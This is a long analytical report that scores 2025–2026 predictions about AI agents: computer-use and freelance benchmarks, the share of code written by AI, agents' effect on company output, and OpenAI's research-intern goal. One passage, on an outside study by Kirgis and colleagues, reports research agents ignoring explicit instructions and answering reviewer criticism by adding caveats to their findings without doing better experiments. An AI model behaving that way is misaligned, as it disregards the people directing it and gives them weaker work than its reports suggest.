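In July 2025 agents were much worse at operating a computer than at programming. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated their time horizon on computer-use tests at about two minutes. This may be because the agents had poor tools.

In OSWorld, one of those tests, an agent has to complete tasks in real programs, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting, and a script checks the final state of the computer. Claude scored 14.9 per cent when Anthropic released computer use in October 2024, and the model behind Operator scored 38.1 per cent three months later. People completed about 72 per cent of the original tasks.

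By September 2026 developers were using a newer version, OSWorld 2.0. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6 per cent at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they can't be compared directly with scores on the original test or with the human result. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which may score higher.

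The Remote Labor Index, published in October 2025 by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tests whether agents can do paid freelance work. It contains 240 projects, including animations, architectural drawings and simple games, that freelancers had already completed for money, taking about 29 hours on average. The agents received the same instructions and files as the freelancers, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agents' work.

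The best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on six of the 240 projects (2.5 per cent). ChatGPT agent, three months after its release, did so on 1.3 per cent. Many results were incomplete or of poor quality, and some files did not open. The scores are for 2025 agents, which came before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how much freelance work agents could do in late 2026.

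### Whether agents reached level 3

In October 2024, Anthropic released a system that met OpenAI's short definition of level 3, "systems that can take actions". OpenAI released one in January 2025. The longer definition requires a system to act on a user's behalf for several days.

Anthropic said in late 2025 that Claude had worked alone for more than 30 hours to build a chat application, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described a team of 16 Claude agents that spent about two weeks writing a C compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a computer. But Carlini had set up the tests that kept the agents on course, and a script started a new session whenever one ended. Both accounts come from Anthropic, and both describe programming projects, which suit agents unusually well.

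Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 per cent success rate on tasks that take a person two working days, but reached 80 per cent only on tasks that take half a day. OpenAI never said how often a level 3 system had to succeed.

Results from real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 35 per cent of research tasks of four to eight hours without help in October 2026, up from 13 per cent in March. Agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

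Naam calculates from company data that agents reached 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. METR's figure of four hours is higher partly because METR times newcomers to a project, who need longer than an expert who knows it. Naam's OpenAI figure also depends on an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Even so, a user who handed over several days of mixed work would have had to check it and redo some of it.

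By early December 2026, developers had shown agents working for days on carefully prepared programming projects, but no outside test had shown that agents could do this reliably across the work users might give them. This report therefore counts the longer version of level 3 as claimed but not reached.

Anthropic said in its February 2025 plan that Claude would do "hours of independent work" that year. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, succeeded about half the time on tasks from METR's older set that take people about two hours. By that measure, Anthropic met its goal three months early. Claude did not reach 80% success on tasks of that length until Mythos Preview in early 2026.

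### The promises compared

Developers avoided most delays by not promising dates. Anthropic announced computer use and Claude Code on the days it released them, and OpenAI did the same with Codex and ChatGPT agent. Google gave dates for two wider releases and was about two months late on both. The second release was a tool for outside developers to build agents that operate a computer.

The table reads "early" in a year as March, and counts a preview as fulfilling a promise of wider access.

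| Statement | Date made | Promised date | Actual date | Slip | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon: early version of a new Alexa | September 2023 | No date | 31 March 2025 | None | None |
| Apple: personalised Siri within the next year | June 2024 | June 2025 | 14 September 2026, preview only | 15 months to preview | 1.3 to preview |
| Altman: level 3 "relatively quickly" after level 2 | September 2024 | No date | Depends on the definition | None | None |
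| Weil: agents reach the mainstream in 2025 | October 2024 | December 2025 | No resolution criterion | Cannot be calculated | None |
| Press reports, not OpenAI: Operator in January | November 2024 | January 2025 | 23 January 2025, preview | Not a company promise | None |
| Google: Jules for more developers in early 2025 | December 2024 | March 2025 | May 2025 | 2 months | 0.7 |
| OpenAI: deep research for $20-a-month subscribers in about a month | 2 February 2025 | 2 March 2025 | 25 February 2025 | −5 days | −0.2 |
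| Anthropic: "hours of independent work", at 50% success | February 2025 | December 2025 | September 2025 | −3 months | −0.3 |
| Anthropic: the same, at 80% success | February 2025 | December 2025 | Early 2026 | About 3 months | About 0.3 |
| Amazon: early access to Alexa+ next month | February 2025 | March 2025 | 31 March 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Apple: delayed Siri in 2026 | March 2025 | December 2026 | 14 September 2026, preview only | −3 months to preview | −0.1 to preview |
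| Google: computer-use tool for more developers "this summer" | May 2025 | August 2025 | 7 October 2025 | 2 months | 0.7 |

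## Predictions about what agents would do at work, 2025 to 2026

In early 2025 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each predicted that AI would soon do much of the work inside companies. Amodei said that it would write 90 per cent of code within six months. Altman said that agents might join the workforce in 2025, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that Meta would probably have an AI as good as a mid-level engineer that year. Interpreted strictly, all three predictions missed their deadlines. The AI-written share of Anthropic's code passed 90 per cent about a year late, but there is much less evidence that agents have changed what companies in general produce.

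### Writing code, finishing work and earning money

Suppose a software project takes ten working days. The programmers spend three days writing code and seven deciding what to build and reviewing, testing and fixing the code. They start using an agent that writes 90 per cent of the code and cuts the three days to half a day. The project now takes 7.5 days, a quarter less. If the agent's code needs two extra days of review, the project takes 9.5 days, only 5 per cent less than the original ten. Even if the team finishes sooner, the product earns nothing if customers don't want it.

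The share of code that AI writes, the speed of the work and the value of the output can therefore change in very different ways. Amodei's prediction was about the share of code, Altman's was mostly about output, and Zuckerberg's was about an engineer's whole job.

### Amodei's 90 per cent

Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025 that "we are not far from the world" in which "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that he expected to be there "in three to six months", or by September 2025. He added that AI "may" be writing essentially all code within twelve months, by March 2026 (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

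He thought programmers would still have to specify what an app should do, make the main design decisions, fit new code to other people's code and judge whether the design was secure, so he did not mean that AI would do 90 per cent of their job. As long as they had those tasks, he thought, AI would make them more productive. He expected AI to take over those tasks too eventually, but gave no date. He gave no probability for the 90 per cent prediction, though earlier in the conversation he had said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within about two to four years.

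Some later accounts dropped the deadline, which makes the prediction much easier to get right. The Indian Express' *‘Claude writing Claude’* reports that Amodei predicted AI would "eventually" write 90 per cent of all code. Verdict's *Is ‘nearly right’ AI generated code becoming an enterprise business risk?* (2026) reports that he predicted AI would eventually generate all code, and describes the prediction as already borne out.

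Amodei also didn't say whose code he meant. Limiting the prediction to Anthropic seems generous, since the company has a strong incentive to use its own product. A commenter on jessicata's list of predictions doubted this, because he expected AI's share of the code to be highest at companies that write a lot of routine code and lower at companies building something new. Another commenter linked to an evaluation that found the prediction false at Anthropic too, when measured in lines of code.

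Anthropic's executives were the first to claim success. On 27 January 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote that AI was generating "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, Verdict reported. Days later Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's chief product officer, recalled Amodei's prediction of 90 per cent and said that "today it's effectively 100%".

But Anthropic later said Claude wrote just over 80 per cent of the code merged into its main codebase in May 2026. Its leaders' estimate of more than 90 per cent included scripts and experimental code, according to The Decoder (2026). Cherny and Krieger may have been generalising from the teams they knew best. Cherny ran a product that Claude largely wrote, and Krieger singled out the company's labs team when he described how people worked.

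The first company-wide count above 90 per cent is for September 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (2026) reports that it comes from the prospectus Anthropic filed with the American financial regulator before selling shares to the public. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so this is better evidence than a remark made on stage. But Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus doesn't define a "contribution", which could be a line, a change or a set of changes. The prospectus also doesn't show how much of Claude's code went into use without human edits. Anthropic acknowledges that several of its internal figures have not been independently verified, and it has a commercial interest in them because it sells Claude Code.

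By Anthropic's own count, Amodei's prediction came true at the company up to 12 months late. The lead time was 6 months, so the slip ratio is up to 2. If Cherny's account is right, the slip was 4 months and the ratio is 0.7.

### Code outside Anthropic

No one has measured AI's share of all new software, but Google is one of the largest companies to publish its own figure. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 per cent of its new code, which engineers then approved. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that the figure had been 50 per cent the previous autumn, so Google was well short of 90 per cent when Amodei's deadline passed.

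In *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI*, Thubron (2026) collected figures from other companies and warned that they are not always comparable. The table adds two surveys, one by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code (described by EconoTimes), and one by JetBrains, which makes programming software (described in *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*, Cross 2026).

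| Company or survey | AI's share | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 90% | "Contributions", which the company does not define |
| Chime, an online financial company | 84%, up from 29% four months earlier | Shipped code, with AI assistance |
| Google, April 2026 | 75% | New code that engineers approved |
| Snap | Over 65% | New code |
| Airbnb | 60% | The chief executive's figure |
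| Fubo, a television streaming service | About 35% | Code completed with AI |
| Microsoft | 20% to 30% | Code in the company's repositories and some projects |
| JetBrains survey, 2026 | 47% | New code |
| Sonar survey, for 2025 | 42% | Code that AI "generated or significantly assisted" |

The Sonar survey is the most useful for judging the prediction, because it covers the year of the deadline. Its 1,149 respondents wrote code or managed programmers. Their answers are estimates, and "significantly assisted" is broader than "written by AI", so the share of their code written by AI was probably below 42 per cent. The company figures are likely to be higher than average, since executives whose companies use little AI have less reason to publicise how much they use.

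Amodei's prediction was therefore wrong for software as a whole in September 2025, and nothing published by early December 2026 shows that it has come true. The slip is at least 15 months, and the slip ratio is at least 2.5. He was right that the share would rise, and it rose very quickly at some companies, but six months was far too short for the whole industry.

Even an accurate figure for AI's share of code can be a poor guide to how much code people write. According to Business Standard, Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the three months to September 2026 as in 2024. For an engineer who wrote 100 lines a day by hand in 2024, that would mean 4,500 lines a day. If Claude wrote 90 per cent of them, the engineer would still be writing 450, more than four times as many as in 2024.

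Anthropic's engineers almost certainly don't work like that, because the company says they spend more time directing and reviewing Claude. But the calculation shows that AI's share of the code can reach 90 per cent because AI adds more code, even if it replaces no human work. Some of the extra code may not be useful. Roman Zednik of the software-testing company Tricentis told Verdict that AI often writes code nobody asked for, which a team must then test or delete.

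### Whether AI made programmers faster

When Amodei made his prediction, METR was running a randomised trial on how AI affected programmers' speed, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). It recruited 16 programmers with years of experience on large open-source projects, who listed 246 real tasks on those projects, such as fixing bugs and adding features. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task, then compared the times. With AI allowed, most of them used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

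The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with it (95% confidence interval of about 2 to 39 per cent). After finishing, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20 per cent. They had accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions, and spent time checking and correcting them.

The trial was small, and its programmers knew their projects unusually well. An AI tool is less useful to someone who already knows where the fault is. The programmers also used tools from early 2025, before the agents now in use, so the trial is not evidence that AI slows programmers down today. The gap between what the programmers believed and what happened is still a good reason to be careful with surveys in which people estimate their own productivity, and with claims by executives who rely on such estimates.

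METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Programmers from the original group now took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent less. Both estimates were consistent with AI having no effect. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the programmers withheld some tasks from the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Those were probably tasks on which AI helped a great deal. METR thought AI was speeding people up more than it had a year earlier, but considered its own data too weak to say by how much.

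Anthropic's study of its own staff, described in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* (2026), suggests one reason why fast agents may not speed up projects much. The agents spent about 80 per cent of each session waiting for a person to give instructions, make a decision or approve something. Between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, the share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 to 22 per cent. Krieger's labs team regularly exchanged proposed changes of 2,000 to 3,000 lines, according to The Indian Express. A person would need hours to read one properly. Anthropic also has Claude review code, which saves time but relies on AI to catch mistakes made by AI.

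### Altman's agents in the workforce

In the January essay *Reflections*, Altman (2025) wrote that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and that they might "materially change the output of companies". The deadline for this prediction was December 2025, 11 months later.

As in Altman's essay of June 2025, the word "may" commits him to very little. AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this prediction as missed, along with Amodei's 90 per cent. That seems too harsh on the part about the "first" agents, which required only a few companies to give agents real work. Companies were doing that with Claude Code and Codex well before the end of 2025.

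The part of Altman's prediction about output is much more demanding. In September 2025 only about one American business in ten told the Census Bureau that it used AI to produce goods or services. The McKinsey survey from mid-2025 found that 23 per cent of organisations were expanding their use of agents in some part of the business. Most companies weren't using agents widely enough for their output to change much. A few software companies may have been exceptions, but Altman's wording suggests a more general change.

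Adoption continued to grow in 2026. By then the Census Bureau had begun asking firms whether they used AI in any business function, a broader question to which more firms could answer yes. The share that did rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026). This includes firms where someone uses a chatbot to draft emails, so the share using agents must be smaller. The survey also counts a ten-person firm the same as a large one, so it is a poor measure of how many workers use AI.

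Large companies moved faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of respondents who saw any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Profits may lag behind adoption, and the effect may have grown at companies that already saw one. Still, more companies should have noticed an effect on profit if agents had quickly changed the output of those that adopted them.

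An effect on output should show up first in software, because programmers took up agents early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), whose work MIT Sloan describes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, followed software from the writing of code to its use. AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. At the upper estimate, programmers were doing more than twice as much coding for each release.

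These results fit the invented project. The agents sped up the writing of code, but people still had to decide what was worth releasing, and users had no more time to try new software. A company in this position could have AI write 90 per cent of its code and still give its customers little more than before. Amodei's prediction would be right about that company, but Altman's would not. Downloads are an imperfect measure of value, since better software may save its existing users time without attracting new ones. Download counts also leave out the software that many companies write only for their own use.

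The best evidence that Altman was merely early comes from Anthropic. Business Today quotes the company's finding that its agents worked more hours than its human staff for the first time in March 2026. By August, the agents that individual employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. An agent's hour is not equivalent to a person's, though. Agents spend 80 per cent of session time waiting, and if the count includes that time, six agent hours contain only about 1.2 hours of activity.

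At the prices customers pay, Anthropic's internal use of Claude would have cost more than its staff by April 2026, according to Business Standard. The comparison leaves out employees' share-based pay. It also doesn't measure what the work produced, but the study of Anthropic's staff includes some results: lawyers processed more contracts, the accounts department processed more invoices and salespeople closed more deals.

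Anthropic's revenue also grew far more than its workforce. Revenue from July to September 2026 was 86 times as high as in the last three months of 2024, while the number of employees grew more than fivefold, from 940 to 5,300. But much of that revenue came from customers' demand for better AI models. According to an analysis cited by Infobae, the figures don't prove that Claude caused the growth or show that engineers have become unnecessary. The company kept hiring, and Thubron reports that its finance chief, Krishna Rao, argued for having more employees because they had become more productive.

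### Zuckerberg's mid-level engineer

On Joe Rogan's podcast in January 2025, Zuckerberg said that "probably in 2025" Meta and its competitors would "have an AI that can effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer" (Fortune, 2025). He expected it to be very expensive to run at first. He also expected AI engineers to build much of the code in Meta's apps "over time", but he set no date for that (Sportskeeda, 2025).

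The prediction was wrong for 2025, unless it only meant that AI would write code as well as a mid-level engineer. Companies also expect a mid-level engineer to take an unclear request, find out what other teams need and deliver something that works several days later, with little supervision. At the end of 2025 the leading models still failed half the time on tasks that take a person about five hours, even when METR had specified the task clearly. The words "effectively" and "sort of" do allow the narrower reading, and agents could write code of that quality for many short tasks in 2025.

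In April 2025 Zuckerberg made a second prediction, which jessicata includes in her list. He guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for Meta's work on its own models, and said he didn't mean autocomplete. This prediction is better than his first because it specifies which code he meant and rules out the easiest way to meet the target. The deadline was October 2026. Counting the code in those projects could settle it, but only Meta can do that.

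Meta's expectations of agents led it to reorganise. Its executives began planning the changes in January and February 2026, and Zuckerberg later said they had been "super optimistic" about tools such as Claude Code. They worried at the time that Meta would adapt too slowly. In May the company laid off about 10 per cent of its workforce and moved roughly 7,000 people to teams focused on AI.

On 2 July Zuckerberg told Meta staff that agent development over at least the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected". He added that the company's bets on its new structure "haven't come to fruition yet". Reuters heard a recording of the meeting, and its report ran in The Straits Times as *Meta’s Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* (2026).

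Zuckerberg's remark has some weight because he made it privately and against Meta's interest in appearing to be ahead. But he was also explaining an unpopular reorganisation to the people who had gone through it, and slow progress in agents was a more comfortable explanation than bad management, though he did acknowledge that executives had misjudged the timing of the changes. He did not say that agents had stopped improving. Tests in the same months showed rapid progress on well-specified programming tasks, so he may have been complaining about how much agents helped with Meta's actual work.

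He then predicted that Meta would see more significant benefits from its AI investments within three to six months, a window that ends in January 2027. He again gave no criterion for judging the prediction, so almost any improvement could count as a more significant benefit.

### How the predictions score

The table separates the readings that lead to different results.

| Prediction | Date made | Due | Outcome | Slip | Slip ratio |
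|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of Anthropic's code, by executives' accounts | March 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 4 months | 0.7 |
| The same, by the company's count | March 2025 | September 2025 | By September 2026 | Up to 12 months | Up to 2 |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of all code | March 2025 | September 2025 | Not shown | At least 15 months | At least 2.5 |
| Altman: first agents at work | January 2025 | December 2025 | Happened during 2025 | None | None |
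| Altman: agents materially change companies' output | January 2025 | December 2025 | Not shown for companies in general | At least 12 months | At least 1.1 |
| Zuckerberg: AI equal to a mid-level engineer, for the whole job | January 2025 | December 2025 | Not shown | At least 12 months | At least 1.1 |
| Zuckerberg: AI writes most code for Meta's work on its models | April 2025 | October 2026 | Needs Meta's own count | Cannot be calculated | None |
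| Zuckerberg: more significant benefits for Meta | July 2026 | January 2027 | Not yet due | None | None |

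## The dated plan for an automated AI researcher, 2025 to 2026

In October 2025 OpenAI said it aimed to have an AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 it announced that it had met the first goal. The claim is defensible if an intern can ask for a lot of help, but OpenAI's definition includes tasks that take a person several days, and its main published results only cover tasks that take up to one day. Anthropic made a much bolder forecast, that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by early 2027, and will probably be wrong.

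### The two dates

Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, presented the plan in a broadcast on 28 October 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, Pachocki said the intern would significantly accelerate human research, and the later system would be fully autonomous and able to run its own research projects. He expected progress to come partly from letting models use more computing power while they work on a problem.

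Altman called the dates "plausible", but he also wrote that they were internal goals and that OpenAI might "totally fail" to meet them. Some later coverage treated these goals as forecasts. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, for example, describes Altman as "predicting" an intern-level assistant. Because he gave no probability, we could learn little about his judgement from whether OpenAI met the dates.

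"Intern" was also vague, since a human intern might tidy up graphs or design and run an experiment. By March 2026, OpenAI had added a task length. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described an "autonomous AI research intern" for tasks that would take a person a few days. OpenAI changed its wording again when it announced that it had met the goal.

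| Date | Intern, due September 2026 | Researcher, due March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Has an intern's abilities and significantly accelerates human research | Runs research projects independently |
| March 2026 | Works autonomously on tasks that take a person a few days | A research system made up of many agents |
| September 2026 | Does well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days | Advances AI research under human supervision |

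OpenAI deserves some credit for settling on "a few days" six months before the deadline, since it could have waited to see what its agents could do. But the September definition is easier to meet than the March one. It requires only "well-defined" tasks, and "under human direction" replaces "autonomous". It also leaves out the original purpose of accelerating research, though OpenAI published evidence on that separately.

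The wording for 2028 has also become weaker. The two versions are compatible, because a system can run a project independently and still have a supervisor, but the newer one would also fit a system that needs a person to step in every day.

### What OpenAI published in September 2026

On 6 September OpenAI announced that, "according to our measurements", it had reached the intern goal. Most of these measured how much its staff used agents. By mid-August the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for fewer total hours than people worked.

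These figures show that researchers found the agents worth using, but not that the agents did an intern's job, since an agent can run all night and produce nothing useful. eWeek similarly notes that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers those agents could replace.

Some of the other evidence was closer to research output. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although OpenAI noted that its computing capacity had also grown. Fewer people were asking for help in one of its main technical support channels, and one team had stopped holding advice sessions for researchers. Fixing broken experiments is useful work for an assistant, and people do give it to interns.

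The most relevant test was whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI had an AI system review past sessions, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent had completed it. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in the last six months, over half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

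OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. If most of those were failures, the true success rate was lower than the published one. OpenAI also called its methods preliminary, which is reasonable for a new kind of measurement but makes them a weak basis for announcing that a goal has been met.

### The November figures

OpenAI published a second report on 18 November, this time with estimates of how often agents succeeded without help. The estimated success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October on two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13 to 35 per cent on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

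The figures behind the average vary widely by kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI and from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same data.

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
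| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better models may not account for the whole improvement. Suppose, for example, that agents succeed on 80 per cent of monitoring tasks and 10 per cent of coding tasks. If a fifth of the tasks are monitoring, the overall success rate is 24 per cent. If researchers later make monitoring half of the tasks, the rate rises to 45 per cent, even though the agents haven't improved.

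The doubling could also understate the improvement, because researchers who trust their agents more may start giving them harder problems. OpenAI's agents almost certainly got better between March and October, given how much its models improved on other tests, but the doubling is only a rough guide to how much.

Use of agents grew faster than their success rate. The median researcher's daily usage was worth $2,400 in October, up 62 per cent in a month and about four times the mid-August figure. More than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once.

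### Whether the intern can do a few days' work

A task that takes a few days requires at least 16 working hours, or 24 if "a few" means three. The longest tasks in OpenAI's headline results take at most eight hours. OpenAI's published results therefore cover most of its definition but not the demanding part, which is doing tasks that take a few days.

The October results allow a rough estimate for longer tasks. If three hours is typical of the shorter group and six hours of the longer one, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are 0.46 ÷ 0.54 = 0.85 at three hours and 0.35 ÷ 0.65 = 0.54 at six. Doubling the length of the task therefore multiplies the odds by about 0.63. If that continues, the odds at 24 hours, two doublings from six, are 0.54 × 0.63 × 0.63 = 0.21, or a success rate of about 18 per cent.

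This estimate follows the shape of METR's curve, but it extrapolates well beyond only two points. The real figure could be much higher for monitoring and close to zero for difficult code. The estimate also describes agents in October, after the announcement. Still, it suggests that OpenAI's agents could sometimes finish a three-day task alone, but usually couldn't.

OpenAI defined an intern as a system that "can carry out" such tasks, without setting a minimum success rate or ruling out human direction. One success in six arguably meets that definition, though a research manager would expect more from an intern hired on that description.

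The best argument for accepting the claim is that human interns need help too. A student who asks one question during a day's work and then finishes it has done well. The definition doesn't rule out interventions, and agents have advantages over students, since a researcher can run a dozen agents overnight and discard the failures.

OpenAI's staff also seem to value the agents more than an intern. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. In a separate survey of 101 staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. These choices were hypothetical, and METR's 2025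 trial of programmers found that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. Still, such lopsided answers are hard to explain if the agents were not useful.

By its target date, OpenAI therefore had an assistant that could do many well-defined research tasks of up to a day, often with help. Only OpenAI's own statements support the claim about tasks lasting a few days. No outsider has tested the system against the definition, so this report counts the stage as claimed rather than reached.

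### Research questions without a clear answer

Peter Kirgis and colleagues published an outside test of research agents in July 2026, which they summarise in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down each paper's main research questions. Agents then had six days, computing resources and thousands of dollars' worth of AI use to answer them. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers in training or found them online. The researchers reviewed both sets of results and firmly rejected them.

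The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering but showed poor judgement. They proposed directions that the reviewers found impressive, then dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course. When AI reviewers pointed out weaknesses, the agents added caveats to their findings instead of doing better experiments. They finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

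A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers gave similar results, so the weakness wasn't confined to Claude. METR tested the same model in June but did not consider the resulting time-horizon figures robust, so they can't be used to establish whether the model could handle tasks lasting several days.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two papers are a tiny sample, and that the reviewers knew the papers came from AI and may have preferred their own approach to the question. They also acknowledge that some of the study's researchers are well known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, though they recruited collaborators who disagreed. One reader added that some of the failures, such as poor budgeting, might come from the scaffold rather than the model.

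The study is only weak evidence against OpenAI's claim, because the intern's tasks are supposed to be well defined and the study's were deliberately open-ended. But the agents also ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore, how often to get feedback and how long the paper could be, and this does bear on the claim because an intern's job is mostly to follow instructions. The results matter more for the 2028 target, since an independent researcher has to decide which ideas deserve another week of work.

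### OpenAI's forecast of small discoveries

A week after announcing the two dates, OpenAI published *AI progress and recommendations* (6 November 2025), in which it expected AI in 2026 "to be capable of making very small discoveries". It was "pretty confident" of having systems that could make more significant ones "in 2028 and beyond", though it added that it could be wrong.

This was the most modest of three versions that year, after Altman's very large discoveries in May and "novel insights" in June.

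Mathematics is the clearest test, because a program can check some proofs step by step. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 produced most of the argument for a solution to Erdős problem 728, one of hundreds of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A second AI system wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify it. Few mathematicians had worked on the problem. The solution is a good example of a very small discovery.

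In September, OpenAI made a far larger claim, announcing that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. The problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, concerns whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. If the solution is right, an AI system solved a Millennium Prize problem about nine months after the deadline in Aidan McLau's forecast, though the system was not one of the o-series models he named.

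The proof is a claim by the company that built the model until mathematicians accept it. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution, but only after it has been published for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it. Official recognition can't come before late 2028.

In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the same model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that they include results on the Riemann zeta function and on a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem. Many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI acknowledged that the others could contain errors.

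A Lean proof is strong evidence, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims, and decide whether the result is new and important. The number 722 is therefore a poor measure of the model's contribution to mathematics. Specialists will need much longer to read the papers than the model took to write them.

Even so, by October the 2026 forecast of "very small" discoveries was almost certainly too cautious for mathematics, unless nearly all of the larger results turn out to be wrong or already known. If the Navier–Stokes proof stands, AI made a very significant discovery at least 15 months before 2028. That wouldn't strictly contradict OpenAI, which gave 2028 as the date from which it was confident, not the earliest possible date, but a reader would reasonably have expected a longer wait.

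Altman's casual guess of May 2025 may turn out to be the most accurate of the three, at least for mathematics. The later versions were more careful but further from what happened. Fields where a discovery needs a laboratory or a clinical trial have no comparable set of results to check, and success in mathematics is weak evidence about those fields.

### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

Anthropic's forecast is older and much more ambitious. In recommendations to the White House in March 2025, it wrote that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It defined this as a system with four abilities:

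- matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines;
- using every interface available to a person who does digital work;
- reasoning through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or even weeks;
- controlling laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

This is far more specific than "AGI", although Anthropic named no tests and gave no probability. Anthropic cited Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* in support of the date it expected, but Amodei had written there only that powerful AI "could" come as early as 2026 and that it might take much longer.

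Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (2025) that Anthropic's forecast was very unlikely to come true because it required progress much faster than existing trends. Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 per cent of code, an easier milestone on the same path, had already missed its deadline. Greenblatt nevertheless welcomed the forecast, because most companies had not committed to a date.

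Greenblatt's scepticism about the pace of progress now looks somewhat too strong. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up development by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, while METR has since estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Greenblatt's main conclusion doesn't depend on that forecast, because a company can double its rate of progress and still be a long way from a system that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields.

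Amodei returned to a wider range in January 2026. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, which made early 2027 the near end of the range, but that it could also be considerably further out.

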